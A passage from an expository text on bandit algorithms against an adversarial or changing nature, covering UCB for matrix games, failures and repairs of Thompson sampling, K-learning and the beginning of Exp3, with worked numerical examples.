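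The delay is much longer when an arm gets worse than when one gets better. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) reports a simulation in which three arms pay off with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 for 10,000 rounds, except that the third arm's probability is 0.9 between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. UCB1 detects the improvement quickly because it has pulled the third arm so rarely that the arm's confidence interval is still wide. After round 5,000, it takes a very long time to go back to the first arm. If the third arm got nearly all the pulls during its 2,000 good rounds, it would need about 8,000 more pulls at 0.4 before its average fell to the first arm's 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds were left. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means* (Jones, Brennan and colleagues, 2021) reports the same asymmetry when all the reward moves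 from one arm to the other halfway through a run. The estimate for the newly good arm soon catches up, while the estimate for the old favourite stays too high.

An improvement can go unnoticed too, if it comes late enough. UCB1 owes its small regret in stochastic problems to pulling inferior arms only about log T times, which leaves very long gaps between pulls. Garivier and Moulines prove that this is a weakness of every policy that explores so little. Let R be a policy's expected regret over T rounds in a stochastic problem, and suppose that it pulls some inferior arm at least a certain constant number of times, but in no more than a certain fraction of the rounds. Then there is another problem, identical except for one stretch of rounds in which the inferior arm becomes the best, where the policy's regret is at least

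C × T/R.

The constant C depends on the reward distributions but not on T. A policy with regret of order log T in the first problem therefore has regret of order at least T/log T in the second, which is nearly proportional to T.

Lattimore and Szepesvári prove a version for two arms with normally distributed noise of variance 1, where C is 1/22 and T must be large enough. Their proof is easy to follow with numbers:

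1. Let T be 100 million, and let arm 2's mean be 1/2 below arm 1's. Suppose that the policy pulls arm 2 only 300 times on average, so its regret is 150.
2. Cut the run into 150 blocks of about 667,000 rounds. The average number of pulls of arm 2 per block is 2, so at least one block has an expected number no higher than that.
3. In that block only, raise arm 2's mean by 1, so that arm 2 is now better than arm 1 by 1/2. The learner can notice this only by pulling arm 2 within the block.
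4. About two noisy observations are too few to detect the change reliably. A standard inequality shows that, with probability of at least about 0.18, the learner pulls arm 2 in less than half of the block.
5. Missing half the block costs about 167,000. Multiplying by 0.18 gives an expected regret of more than 30,000.

The general proof uses the same argument, with the number of blocks proportional to the number of pulls. When there are fewer pulls, a change can go undetected within a longer block.

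Since the two regrets multiply to at least C × T, they cannot both be much smaller than √T. To be protected against a change, a learner must give up logarithmic regret when nothing changes. Jones and colleagues balance the regret from checking inferior arms against the regret from noticing a change late, and find that the number of checks should grow like √T. With two changes in the example above, their formula gives around 20,000 pulls of arm 2 instead of 300.

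The regret in this theorem is dynamic regret. The same learner does well against the game value, because arm 1's mean reward stays the same and the learner only misses a gain on another arm. Written as a matrix game, the example has one column for the ordinary state and one for the altered state. Nature can always stay in the ordinary state, so the value is arm 1's mean, which the learner earns in nearly every round. A familiar arm that gets worse is a greater threat to a guarantee against the game value, because an outdated average can keep the learner pulling that arm after its mean falls below the value.

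### When the standard algorithms are the right choice

If nature draws its column independently from one fixed distribution, the problem is an ordinary stochastic bandit, and the assumptions behind UCB1 and Thompson sampling hold. The best arm then earns at least the game value v per round on average, because no distribution over columns can keep every arm's mean reward below v.

Suppose that nature tosses a fair coin in each of 10,000 rounds of the running example. Arm 1 then earns 1/3 per round on average, and arm 2 earns 1/6. The bound of Auer and colleagues implies that UCB1 pulls arm 2 fewer than 2,700 times on average, so it loses less than 450 compared with always playing arm 1. UCB1 therefore earns at least 2,880 on average, while the minimax mixture earns 2,222, because UCB1 learns the best response to this particular nature and the mixture does not adapt.

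Standard algorithms can keep their advantage even when nature changes to some extent. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested a nature that redrew its distribution every 50 rounds. The ordinary versions of UCB and Thompson sampling had the highest average rewards, but also the most rounds with a negative reward. A learner may therefore reasonably prefer them if it can tolerate periods of poor results and has good reason to think that nature is not responding to its choices.

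Sometimes the learner can also remove the instability. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that an environment may look non-stationary only because the learner is ignoring something it could observe. Advertisements for gym memberships do better in January than in July, so an arm's mean appears to drift if the algorithm ignores the date. If the algorithm instead treats each month as a separate problem, each problem is much steadier. This works only for information available before the choice, such as the date, and not for the patient's trait in the clinical trial.

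## How does optimism about the whole game protect the learner?

UCB1 keeps one average per arm, so it doesn't use nature's actions even when the learner can see them. O'Donoghue and colleagues extend it to "UCB for matrix games", which keeps a separate average for every pair of an arm and an action of nature. They prove that, whatever nature does, the extended algorithm's Nash-value regret grows no faster than √T, apart from a logarithmic factor.

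Both algorithms rely on *optimism*, which means acting on estimates that are, with high probability, at least as good as the true values. UCB1 uses such an estimate for each arm. In the matrix version, the learner uses one for every entry of the matrix, but then assumes nature will play the resulting game as harmfully as it can.

### The algorithm

The learner knows K, M and T, and knows that every entry of the matrix lies between 0 and 1. For each arm i and each action j of nature, it records n_ij, the number of times the pair has come up, and Ā_ij, the average reward in those rounds (0 if there were none). Each round has four steps:

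1. For every pair, the learner adds a bonus to the average: Ã_ij = Ā_ij + √(2 log(2T²KM) / n_ij). The logarithm is natural, and a count of 0 is treated as 1.
2. It treats Ã as the payoff matrix of a game and uses linear programming to find the mixed strategy with the highest guaranteed reward.
3. It draws an arm from that mixed strategy and pulls it.
4. It sees the reward and nature's action, and updates the count and average of that one pair.

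UCB1 begins by trying every arm once. Here the learner cannot try every pair, because nature chooses the column. Step 1 instead gives every unseen pair a bonus above 1, so its estimate is higher than any true entry could be.

The learner computes its estimates deterministically but draws its arm at random. An opponent who knows the algorithm and the history can compute the matrix Ã and the mixed strategy, but cannot tell which arm the learner will draw. Nature could hold UCB1 to a reward of 0 because it could predict which arm UCB1 would play.

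Ito and colleagues study a closely related algorithm, Maximin-UCB, which also builds an optimistic matrix but then plays the single arm whose smallest entry is largest. This algorithm suits a learner who only wants to match the pure-strategy maximin value, which is 0 in the running example.

### One round of the running example

Suppose that T is 1,000,000 and that every pull pays either 1 or 0, with the matrix giving the probability of a 1. The bonus is then 7.71/√n. After 17,000 rounds, the learner's records might look like this:

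| Pair | Count | Average | Bonus | Optimistic estimate | True entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, nature plays 1 | 900 | 0.66 | 0.257 | 0.917 | 0.667 |
| Arm 1, nature plays 2 | 3,600 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0 |
| Arm 2, nature plays 1 | 2,500 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0 |
| Arm 2, nature plays 2 | 10,000 | 0.34 | 0.077 | 0.417 | 0.333 |

If the learner plays arm 1 with probability p, the optimistic matrix gives an expected reward of 0.917p + 0.154(1 − p) when nature plays 1 and 0.128p + 0.417(1 − p) when nature plays 2. Both equal 0.345 at p = 0.25, so the learner draws arm 1 with probability 1/4 and arm 2 with probability 3/4.

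The promise of 0.345 is much too high, since the game's value is only 0.222. With p = 1/4, the learner earns 1/6 on average if nature plays 1, and 1/4 if nature plays 2. A nature that knows the matrix and the mixed strategy will play 1, and the learner will fall short of the game's value by 1/18, or about 0.056.

The mistake comes mainly from column 1, which nature has played in only a fifth of the rounds. The bonuses there make arm 2 appear to earn something when nature plays 1, and they make arm 1's prize look bigger than it is, so the learner underestimates how often it needs to draw arm 1. But nature can exploit this only by playing 1, which gives the learner another observation of column 1. If the learner draws arm 2 and receives 0, the count for arm 2 in column 1 rises to 2,501 and its estimate falls by about 0.00003. This correction is tiny, but the learner makes another in every round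 in which nature exploits the mistake.

### Why the total loss stays small

To turn this observation into a bound, the proof first checks that the estimates are optimistic. O'Donoghue and colleagues assume noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1. For a given pair and number of visits, the average is then off by more than one bonus, in either direction, with probability at most 1/(T²KM), by Chernoff's inequality. There are KM pairs and at most T possible visit counts for each, so the chance of any such error during the run is at most 1/T. The learner can lose at most 1 per round, or T in total, so these errors add at most 1 to the expected regret.

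The proof has to cover every possible visit count because nature influences when a pair comes up. But nature cannot bias the averages this way, because it picks its column before the noise is drawn.

Now suppose that every estimate is at least as high as the true entry. The minimax mixture for the true game earns at least v against every column of A, so it earns at least v against every column of Ã too. The learner's mixed strategy x_t has the best guarantee in Ã, so it also earns at least v there. Whatever mixed strategy y_t nature uses,

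v ≤ x_tᵀÃy_t.

Subtracting the learner's true expected reward from both sides gives

v − x_tᵀAy_t ≤ x_tᵀ(Ã − A)y_t.

The left side is the learner's expected loss in the round, and the right side is the expected overestimate of the pair that comes up. In the worked round, if nature plays 1, the learner overestimates arm 1's entry by 0.250 and arm 2's by 0.154. Weighted by 1/4 and 3/4, these average 0.178, well above the actual loss of 0.056.

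This inequality holds for every y_t, so it doesn't matter whether nature knows the matrix, remembers the history, or computes the most harmful reply to x_t in every round. But nature must not see the drawn arm, because the right side assumes the two players draw independently.

It remains to add up the overestimates. Each is roughly one bonus, √(2L/n), where L stands for log(2T²KM). Over n visits to the same pair, the bonuses add up to about √(2L) times the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n. That sum is at most 2√n, as Lin (2025), in *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, proves by induction. A pair that comes up n_ij times therefore contributes about √(8L·n_ij) at most. The counts add up to T, and the sum of their square roots is largest when they are all equal, which gives a total of about

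2√2 × √(KMT log(2T²KM)).

In the running example with a million rounds, the worst case is 250,000 visits to each of the four pairs. The bonuses then add up to about 7,700 for each pair and about 31,000 for all four.

Changes in nature's behaviour can mislead UCB1, but they don't harm a learner that is optimistic about the whole game. Each entry of the matrix has the same mean whenever it comes up, so old observations stay valid when nature changes how it plays. An unusual run of one column affects only how quickly the learner learns that column's means.

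O'Donoghue and colleagues consider it crucial that the optimism is deterministic, since the learner would otherwise be too pessimistic in some rounds, which an informed opponent could exploit. Lin's work suggests that some randomness in the estimates is harmless. The algorithm adds random noise to every estimate, on top of a bonus up to twice as large, and still has regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof requires estimates that very rarely fall below the truth, which a large enough bonus can ensure despite the noise.

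### Columns that nature hides

Since nature chooses the columns, it can keep the learner from observing one of them for any number of rounds. Suppose nature plays column 1 for the first 100,000 of a million rounds. The estimates in column 2 stay at 7.71, so after the first few rounds column 2 looks harmless and only column 1 affects the linear program's solution. The learner picks whichever arm has the higher estimate in column 1, much as UCB1 would. It pulls arm 2 only about 125 times and earns nearly 2/3 per round, three times the game value. It still has no data on column 2, but this doesn't reduce its reward while nature avoids that column.

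Suppose nature switches permanently to column 2 while the learner is playing arm 1. The learner earns nothing for about 125 rounds. By then its estimate for arm 1 in column 2 has fallen below its estimate in column 1, which is 0.69. Column 2 now looks like the worse column for arm 1, so the learner begins to mix in arm 2. During the delay, it earns about 28 less than it would have at the game value. Under UCB1, arm 1's average would still include the 100,000 good rounds, so the learner would keep pulling it for tens of thousands more.

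The bound already covers this loss, without counting the learner's earlier gains. The large bonuses in column 2 are the first terms of the sums for those pairs. Each one adds to the learner's loss at most once, whether nature reveals the column in the first round or the last.

Zhang uses a simpler version of the same idea in a later algorithm. The algorithm sets an entry's estimate to 1, the highest possible reward, until the pair has come up h times, and then uses the observed average. Zhang's rewards lie between −1 and 1, so an overestimate makes the learner lose at most 2 in reward per visit. The total loss from poorly known entries is therefore at most 2hKM, whatever order nature reveals them in.

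### How strong is the guarantee?

The published theorem bounds the regret by 1 + 2√(KMT log(2T²KM)). The constant 2 is smaller than the proof supports. For a pair with n visits, O'Donoghue and colleagues bound the sum of the bonuses by √(4Ln), but summing 1/√s gives √(8Ln), which raises the constant to 2√2.

The proof also treats each overestimate as exactly one bonus. The average can be too high by up to another bonus, so a fully safe version has to allow two, which makes the constant 4√2. This is probably too cautious, because the bonus has a large safety margin and averages are rarely off by nearly that much. Neither correction changes the rate.

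The table below gives the bounds for the running example, leaving out the extra 1. The last row gives the regret of a learner who earns nothing, the worst possible result.

| Bound on the regret | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 2, as published | 504 | 21,800 |
| Constant 2√2 | 713 | 30,800 |
| Constant 4√2 | 1,426 | 61,700 |
| Learner who earns nothing | 222 | 222,222 |

Over a million rounds, the bound with constant 2√2 limits the average loss per round to about 0.03, compared with a game value of 0.22. Over 1,000 rounds, all three bounds are larger than the worst possible regret, so they rule nothing out. The bound becomes informative at about 14,000 rounds with 2√2 and at about 63,000 with 4√2. Few clinical trials have that many patients, but an advertising system may run that many rounds in a day.

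The bound also grows with the number of columns. If the doctors distinguished 100 traits instead of two, the 2√2 bound for a million patients would be about 232,000, or 0.23 per patient. Recording nature's action in more detail gives the learner a more accurate game but spreads the same observations over more entries.

These figures are upper limits, and the learner may lose much less. But Maiti and colleagues show that nature can force this algorithm to lose on the order of √(T log T) in the running example, although other methods can do better.

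The bound limits total regret, so individual rounds can still go badly. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, point out that optimistic algorithms keep regret low by playing well in most rounds, but occasionally play a bad action to explore. In a clinical trial, a patient treated in one of those rounds would get a bad treatment even though the average regret is low.

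### What the method needs and what it gives up

The learner has to see nature's action after each round, or it cannot assign the reward to the right pair of actions. A commuter who knows only how long the trip took, for example, cannot use the method. Hait and colleagues list several settings where the requirement is realistic. Companies can see their competitors' prices, bidders in advertising auctions can see the winning bid, and the defender of a computer system may see which targets an attacker probed.

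The matrix must also stay fixed. If a treatment slowly loses its effect on patients with trait 1, the average for that pair goes out of date, just as UCB1's averages do. And the learner needs to know the range of the entries and the scale of the noise. Without a known upper limit, no finite estimate for an unseen pair is certain to be optimistic. The range need not be 0 to 1, because the learner can shift and rescale the rewards. The bonus also depends on T, but a learner who does not know T can plan for a short run, then restart with longer ones, as Zhang's algorithm does.

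The main drawback is that the learner does not exploit a weak or indifferent nature. In the running example, its mixed strategy approaches the minimax mixture as it learns the matrix. If nature tosses a fair coin, that mixture earns 1/9 less per round than always playing arm 1. Over a million rounds the difference is about 111,000, more than three times the loss of 31,000 that the guarantee allows. The learner could see from its counts that nature plays both actions equally often, but the linear program ignores those frequencies and optimizes for the worst column. The exception is a column that nature never plays. Its estimates stay high, so the learner can exploit its absence.

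*Stochastic matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020), the preprint of the same paper, defends this caution with a game of rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays scissors 60 per cent of the time, and rock and paper 20 per cent each. Exp3, an algorithm designed for low external regret, learns to play rock every time, which wins an average of 0.4 points per round. UCB for matrix games learns to play all three moves equally often, which wins nothing on average. But if the opponent switches to paper, Exp3 keeps losing until it adapts, while the equal mixture still averages zero.

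## Why does Thompson sampling fail against nature, and what repairs it?

UCB for matrix games replaces the unknown matrix with an optimistic estimate and solves the resulting game. Thompson sampling has an equally natural extension, in which a random draw takes the place of the optimistic estimate. In the version that O'Donoghue and colleagues define, each round has three steps:

1. The learner draws a complete payoff matrix from its posterior.
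2. It computes the minimax mixture for that matrix and draws an arm from it.
3. It sees the reward and nature's action, and updates the posterior.

This improves on ordinary Thompson sampling, which only looks for the single best arm. A learner who becomes certain of the matrix will play the true minimax mixture from then on. But nature can keep the learner from ever becoming certain and make it lose the same amount per round forever.

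### A game whose key entry stays hidden

In the following game, the learner knows every entry except r, which is either 1 or −1 with equal probability.

| | Nature plays 1 | Nature plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm 1** | r | 0 |
| **Arm 2** | 0 | −1 |

If r = 1, arm 1 is better in both columns, so the learner should always play it. The game is then worth 0, because nature can always play column 2. If r = −1, each arm loses 1 in one of the columns. The learner should then toss a fair coin to choose an arm, and the game is worth −1/2.

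Suppose that r is 1 and nature plays column 2 in every round. The learner never observes r, because column 1 never comes up, so its posterior stays at one half for each value. In half the rounds it draws r = 1 and plays arm 1, which is correct. In the other half it draws r = −1 and tosses the coin. It therefore plays arm 2 a quarter of the time and loses 1 each time it does. Over T rounds it loses T/4 on average in a game whose value is 0.

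In a hypothetical clinical trial, treatment 1 has no effect on patients with trait 2, while treatment 2 harms them. Treatment 1 either helps or harms patients with trait 1, and the doctors don't know which. If every patient has trait 2, the doctors never find out, and Thompson sampling keeps giving a quarter of them the harmful treatment to avoid a risk that applies only to patients with trait 1. Nature can cause this failure without adapting to the doctors' choices, by playing the same column in every round.

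### Losses that teach nothing

In a stochastic bandit, Thompson sampling corrects its own mistakes. It pulls an inferior arm only when it samples a model in which that arm is best, and the pull then tests that model. If the rewards are lower than the model predicts, the posterior shifts and the learner repeats the mistake less often. In this setting, a round can have high expected regret only if it also gives the learner information about which arm is best.

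Against an opponent, the learner's observations can fail to test the mistaken belief that drives its choices. The learner plays arm 2 because it is wrong about what arm 1 pays in column 1, and it could correct that belief only if nature played column 1. Each pull of arm 2 in column 2 confirms that this pair pays −1, which the learner already knew.

This is why O'Donoghue and colleagues insist on deterministic optimism. Thompson sampling is too pessimistic about r in half of the rounds, whereas UCB for matrix games would estimate the unseen r at above 1 in every round, so it would not hedge against r = −1.

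### What nature has to know

The regret of T/4 applies only to the matrix with r = 1. If r is −1 and nature still plays 2 in every round, Thompson sampling loses 1/4 per round in a game worth −1/2, so it beats the game value by 1/4 per round. Averaged over the two equally likely values of r, its regret is 0.

This average is the Bayesian regret, and Thompson sampling keeps it low against any nature that doesn't know the matrix. Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, proved a bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for games in which the players' actions also move them between states. The opponent may use the whole history and change its policy at any time. Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, proved a similar result for games played in episodes. A matrix game is the special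 case with one state and one round per episode, where their bound becomes

37 × √(KMT log(KMT)).

The proof relies on the fact that, given the history, the true matrix and the drawn matrix have the same distribution, so the two games have the same value on average. The rest is similar to the proof for UCB for matrix games, with the drawn entries in place of the optimistic ones.

The first step fails if nature knows the matrix, because nature's choices then carry information that is missing from the learner's posterior. Suppose nature plays column 2 whenever r = 1 and tosses a fair coin whenever r = −1. When r = −1, both arms earn −1/2 on average, so the regret is 0. The Bayesian regret is therefore half of T/4, or T/8. Another learner might take the long absence of column 1 as evidence that r = 1, but Thompson sampling updates only on the rewards.

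So the counterexample depends either on judging the learner by a single matrix or on a nature that knows r. Both are reasonable in a robust problem. For example, a hospital that runs only one trial has reason to judge the learner by a single matrix, because it doesn't benefit from how well the learner would have done if r had been −1.

### K-learning

O'Donoghue and colleagues propose a different Bayesian method, called K-learning, where K stands for "knowledge" and has nothing to do with the number of arms. It uses the whole posterior in every round instead of a single draw. For each arm i, the learner computes the *cumulant generating function*,

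K_i(y) = log E[exp(Σ_j A_ij y_j)],

where E is the average over the posterior. The exponential gives extra weight to high values of the entries, so uncertainty raises this quantity. The learner then finds the mixed strategy y for nature, and the positive number τ, called the temperature, that minimise

τ × log(Σ_i exp K_i(y/τ)).

This is a convex problem, which standard software solves efficiently. Finally, the learner draws arm i with probability proportional to exp K_i(y/τ), using the y and τ it found.

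If the posterior for each entry is an independent Gaussian with mean m_ij and variance s_ij², the formula becomes easier to read:

τ K_i(y/τ) = Σ_j y_j m_ij + Σ_j y_j² s_ij² / (2τ).

The first sum is the learner's expected reward from arm i if nature mixes according to y. The second is a bonus proportional to the variance. The learner adds the two to get a score and plays each arm with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), so a low temperature τ concentrates play on the highest scores. Minimising over y makes nature as harmful as possible, given those scores.

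UCB's bonus is proportional to 1/√n after n observations, whereas a variance falls like 1/n. Optimizing the temperature recovers the 1/√n rate. For example, if there is only one column and all K arms have the same mean and the same variance s², the best temperature is s/√(2 log K), and the minimum exceeds the mean by s√(2 log K), which is proportional to the standard deviation.

K-learning makes no mistakes in the game with the hidden r. The quantity exp K_1(y/τ) is the average of exp(y₁/τ) and exp(−y₁/τ), which is never less than 1. For arm 2, the corresponding quantity is exp(−y₂/τ), which is positive. The sum is always greater than 1, so the objective is always greater than 0. If nature plays only column 2, the objective is

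τ log(1 + exp(−1/τ)),

which tends to 0 as τ does. So 0 is the lowest value that the objective can approach, and it does so only as the temperature goes to 0. Arm 2's weight relative to arm 1's is then exp(−1/τ), which also vanishes. The learner always plays arm 1, and although it never discovers r, this costs it nothing.

### The guarantee for K-learning

The Bayesian regret of K-learning is at most

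2√(KMT log K (1 + log T)).

In the running example with a million rounds, this is about 12,800. The proof assumes that uncertainty about each entry shrinks at least as fast as a Gaussian variance of 1/n, and it has three parts.

First, the minimum that the learner computes is at least the posterior average of the game's value. For any y, averaging the exponential of the best arm's reward and then taking the logarithm gives at least that reward's average. The exponential of the best arm's reward is the largest of the arms' exponentials, so replacing it with their sum raises the figure again.

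Second, the learner's mixture x and the minimising pair (y, τ) form a saddle point, like the two minimax strategies in a matrix game. The computed minimum therefore remains an upper bound on the value if nature's actual mixture replaces the y that the learner computed, and any other temperature replaces τ. Subtracting the expected reward leaves a bound on the expected loss in the round,

Σ_ij x_i y_j² / (2τ n_ij) + τ H(x),

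where n_ij counts past visits to the pair (with 0 treated as 1) and H(x), the entropy of the learner's mixture, is at most log K.

Third, the proof sums the loss over all rounds. Pair (i, j) is visited with probability x_i y_j, and each pair's terms 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … sum to at most 1 + log T. The first part of the loss therefore totals at most KM(1 + log T)/(2τ), and the second at most τT log K. Raising the temperature τ shrinks the first part but increases the second. The proof allows any temperature, so letting it fall like 1/√t balances the two parts and gives the bound.

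### Why an average is a weaker promise

A worst-case bound, like the one for UCB for matrix games, holds for every matrix and therefore for every average over matrices. A Bayesian bound allows large regret on some matrices if low regret on others offsets it. This offset can be large because Nash-value regret can be negative.

Suppose the prior in the counterexample gives r = 1 a probability of 1/10 instead of 1/2. K-learning's minimum is then at a temperature of about 0.28, and the learner plays arm 2 about 11 per cent of the time. If r is in fact 1 and nature always plays 2, the learner never sees r and loses about 0.11 per round. Thompson sampling would lose 0.45 per round, so K-learning does better, but both losses grow in proportion to T.

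This doesn't contradict the theorem. The computed minimum is about −0.11, which is above −0.45, the average value of the game under this prior, but below 0, the value when r = 1. K-learning is optimistic relative to the average value, and this learner faces an unusually favourable game. The same play beats the game value by about 0.39 per round in the other nine cases out of ten.

The proof also lets nature's mixture depend on the history but not on the unknown matrix. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe the result as holding against any opponent, even one that plays a best response, but the modified example shows that it can fail when nature knows the matrix. A nature that knew r could play 2 when r = 1 and toss a coin when r = −1. K-learning's Bayesian regret would then grow by about 0.011 per round, so in a long enough run it would exceed any bound of order √T. UCB for matrix games gives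 a firmer guarantee against an opponent that may know the matrix.

*Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling* (O'Donoghue and Lattimore, 2021) refines K-learning by giving each arm its own temperature. For each mixture the learner might play, the method computes an upper estimate, allowing for uncertainty, of what that mixture can guarantee, and it plays the mixture with the highest estimate. In the original counterexample, the coin toss has an estimate of −1/2, below the game's average value of −1/4, so no allowance for uncertainty can justify it, and the refined method always plays arm 1. Its Bayesian bound is smaller than K-learning's by a factor of √2, and it also assumes that nature acts only on the history.

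### Drawing several times and keeping the best

Another repair keeps the random draws but makes them optimistic. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games*, aim for low external regret, because they want the learner to exploit weak opponents. After each round, their learner does the following:

1. It looks at the column that nature played and, for each arm, takes several posterior draws of the entry in that column.
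2. It keeps the largest draw for each arm, moved to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. This is the arm's imagined reward.
3. It passes all the imagined rewards to an algorithm designed for learners who see every arm's reward.

One such algorithm is Hedge, which multiplies each arm's weight by an exponential of its reward. Another is regret matching, which weights each arm by how much more it would have earned so far than the learner did, and gives no weight to an arm that would have earned less.

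With one draw per arm, regret matching can get stuck. Suppose each arm pays 1 if nature plays the column with the same number and 0.9 otherwise, so the game is worth 0.95. Nature knows the learner's probabilities and plays the most harmful column. If the learner settles on arm 2, nature plays column 1, and the learner earns 0.9 in every round. Arm 1 would now pay 1, but the learner hasn't tried it in this column, so it draws an estimate from its prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A single draw, clipped to between 0 and 1, averages about 0.32, which is far below 0.9, so regret matching keeps favoring arm 2. Li and colleagues prove that the learner stays stuck forever with positive probability.

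The largest of ten draws, cut off in the same way, averages about 0.95. Arm 1 now looks slightly better than arm 2, its accumulated regret grows, and the learner eventually returns to it.

The bound has two parts. One is the regret of the algorithm that receives the imagined rewards, which is of order √(T log K) for Hedge. The other is of order

√(T × I × log(KT)),

where I is the amount of information that the history can contain about the matrix. If the entries are unrelated, I is of order KM log T, and the total is again about √(KMT) with logarithmic factors. If each entry is a linear function of d known features, I is only of order d log T, however many arms and columns there are. Routes that share roads have related travel times, for example, so one trip teaches a commuter about many routes.

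The guarantee requires Gaussian priors and noise, and the learner must see nature's actions. Although Li and colleagues state the theorem for the worst sequence of columns, their proof averages over the prior and assumes that, given the history, nature's column is independent of the matrix. Like K-learning's proof, it therefore doesn't cover the case where nature knows the matrix.

The proof also needs far more draws than seem necessary in practice. For two arms in round one million, its formula gives about 143,000 draws per arm, whereas the experiments used 10 to 30, with little difference in the results. With 143,000 draws, the largest almost always exceeds the posterior mean by at least 3.9 standard deviations, so the method behaves much like an upper confidence bound.

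### When one learner plays both sides

Ordinary Thompson sampling needs no repair if the opponent isn't trying to hide anything. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, study centralised self-play, in which a single learner chooses for both players. The learner first observes every entry of the payoff matrix once. Then, in each round, it draws one matrix from the posterior, computes both players' minimax strategies for it, and plays them against each other.

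They score the learner by the *duality gap*, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

(max over i of (Ay)_i) − (min over j of (xᵀA)_j).

The gap is zero exactly when both strategies are minimax. For every fixed game with a unique pair of minimax strategies, the expected gap summed over T rounds is at most

C₁√T + C₂ log T + C₃,

apart from a small adjustment inside the logarithm, with constants that depend on the game. If neither player needs to randomise, C₁ is zero and the total grows only like log T. Small errors in the estimates shift the probabilities in a mixed strategy, but they don't change which single action is best.

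Abe and colleagues also calculate the exact long-run coefficient of √T. For the running example with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, their formula gives a total gap of about 4.8σ√T across both players. With σ = 1, that is about 4,800 over a million rounds.

The counterexample shows why self-play is much easier. Suppose again that r = 1 and that the players skip the initial observation of every entry. When the learner draws r = −1, it picks arm 1 or 2 with equal probability. In self-play, nature uses the same mistaken draw and also picks between two columns with equal probability. They therefore choose arm 1 and column 1, the pair that reveals r, with probability 1/4. This takes four such draws on average, each with a duality gap of 1, so the expected total gap is 4, however long the game lasts.

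Abe and colleagues have to prove that something similar happens in every game with a unique solution, because their algorithm does not explore deliberately after the first observations. They show that it keeps drawing matrices close to the true one with at least some fixed probability, and that these draws lead it to observe every entry the minimax strategies depend on.

The repair doesn't need a single learner either. Yueh and colleagues prove that Bayesian regret stays of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the two players use Thompson sampling with separate draws. In the counterexample, the players would then reveal r with probability 3/16 per round. The repair depends on nature's side also acting on an uncertain belief about r. A hospital could arrange this in a simulation, where it chooses the patients' traits as well as their treatments, but not in the trial itself.

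## What can be guaranteed when nature's actions are not observed?

UCB for matrix games and its Bayesian alternatives require the learner to see nature's actions. A learner that can't see them, like the commuter who only checks the clock on arrival, can still keep its total loss relative to the game value to about √T. It can do this with methods that computer scientists developed for a problem without a matrix.

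### The adversarial bandit

*Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) introduced the adversarial bandit. In each round, nature gives every arm any reward it chooses between 0 and 1, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. Nature may use the whole history, but it must fix the rewards before the learner draws its arm. The learner aims for low external regret.

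This goal predates adversarial bandits. In 1957, the statistician James Hannan published a strategy for repeated games. *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) describes it as playing a smoothed version of the best response to the opponent's past moves. Few people noticed the result until computer scientists rediscovered it in the 1990s. A learner whose external regret per round approaches zero in the long run is now called *Hannan consistent*.

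Hannan's player had to know the payoffs and see the opponent's moves. Alfredo Baños showed in 1968 that a player who sees only its own payoffs can also approach the game value, and Nimrod Megiddo later proposed another strategy for this. Auer and colleagues call both strategies "extremely inefficient", and their own algorithm was the first to approach the value at a good rate.

### How Exp3 works

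The algorithm is called Exp3, for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". The learner keeps a weight w_i for every arm, starting at 1, and chooses a number γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much it explores. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner gives arm i the probability p_i = (1 − γ) w_i / W + γ/K, where W is the sum of the weights.
2. It draws an arm from these probabilities and receives that arm's reward, g_i.
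3. It estimates the reward of the pulled arm as g_i / p_i, and the reward of every other arm as 0.
4. It multiplies the weight of the pulled arm by exp(η g_i / p_i), where the learning rate η is γ/K.

Step 3 looks odd, since the estimate for the pulled arm is usually too high and the others are too low. But the errors cancel on average. The learner pulls arm i with probability p_i, so the average estimate is

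p_i × (g_i / p_i) + (1 − p_i) × 0 = g_i.

The estimate is therefore unbiased for every arm, including those the learner did not pull. An ordinary average of observed rewards can be biased when rewards change, because it depends on when the learner pulled the arm. The calculation requires nature to fix g_i before the draw.

Suppose there are two arms, each chosen with probability 1/2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The learner pulls arm 1 and receives 1. Its estimate is 1 / (1/2) = 2, so it multiplies arm 1's weight by exp(0.2), or about 1.22. Arm 1's share of the total weight rises to 1.22/2.22, or about 0.55. With two arms, a learning rate of 0.1 makes γ 0.2, so the uniform part of step 1 lowers the new probability slightly, to 0.54.

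Mixing in the uniform distribution stops the learner from abandoning an arm that starts badly and improves later. It also keeps each arm's probability at or above γ/K, so no estimate exceeds K/γ and the exponent in step 4 is at most 1.

### Why the regret is of order √(KT log K)

The proof tracks the total weight W, which starts at K. Let G be the learner's total reward and Ĝ_j the sum of the estimates for arm j.

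1. At the end, W is at least as large as the weight of any single arm j, which is exp(η Ĝ_j). So the logarithm of W has grown by at least η Ĝ_j − ln K.
2. The learner's own reward limits this growth. For z ≤ 1, e^z is at most 1 + z + (e − 2)z². Apply this with z equal to η times each arm's estimate, and average over the arms with weights p_i. The linear terms add up to η times the reward that the learner received.
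3. The squared terms are the cost of guessing. An estimate of size 1/p_i is large when p_i is small, but it occurs only with probability p_i and has weight p_i in the average. The squared estimates therefore contribute at most η²K per round on average.
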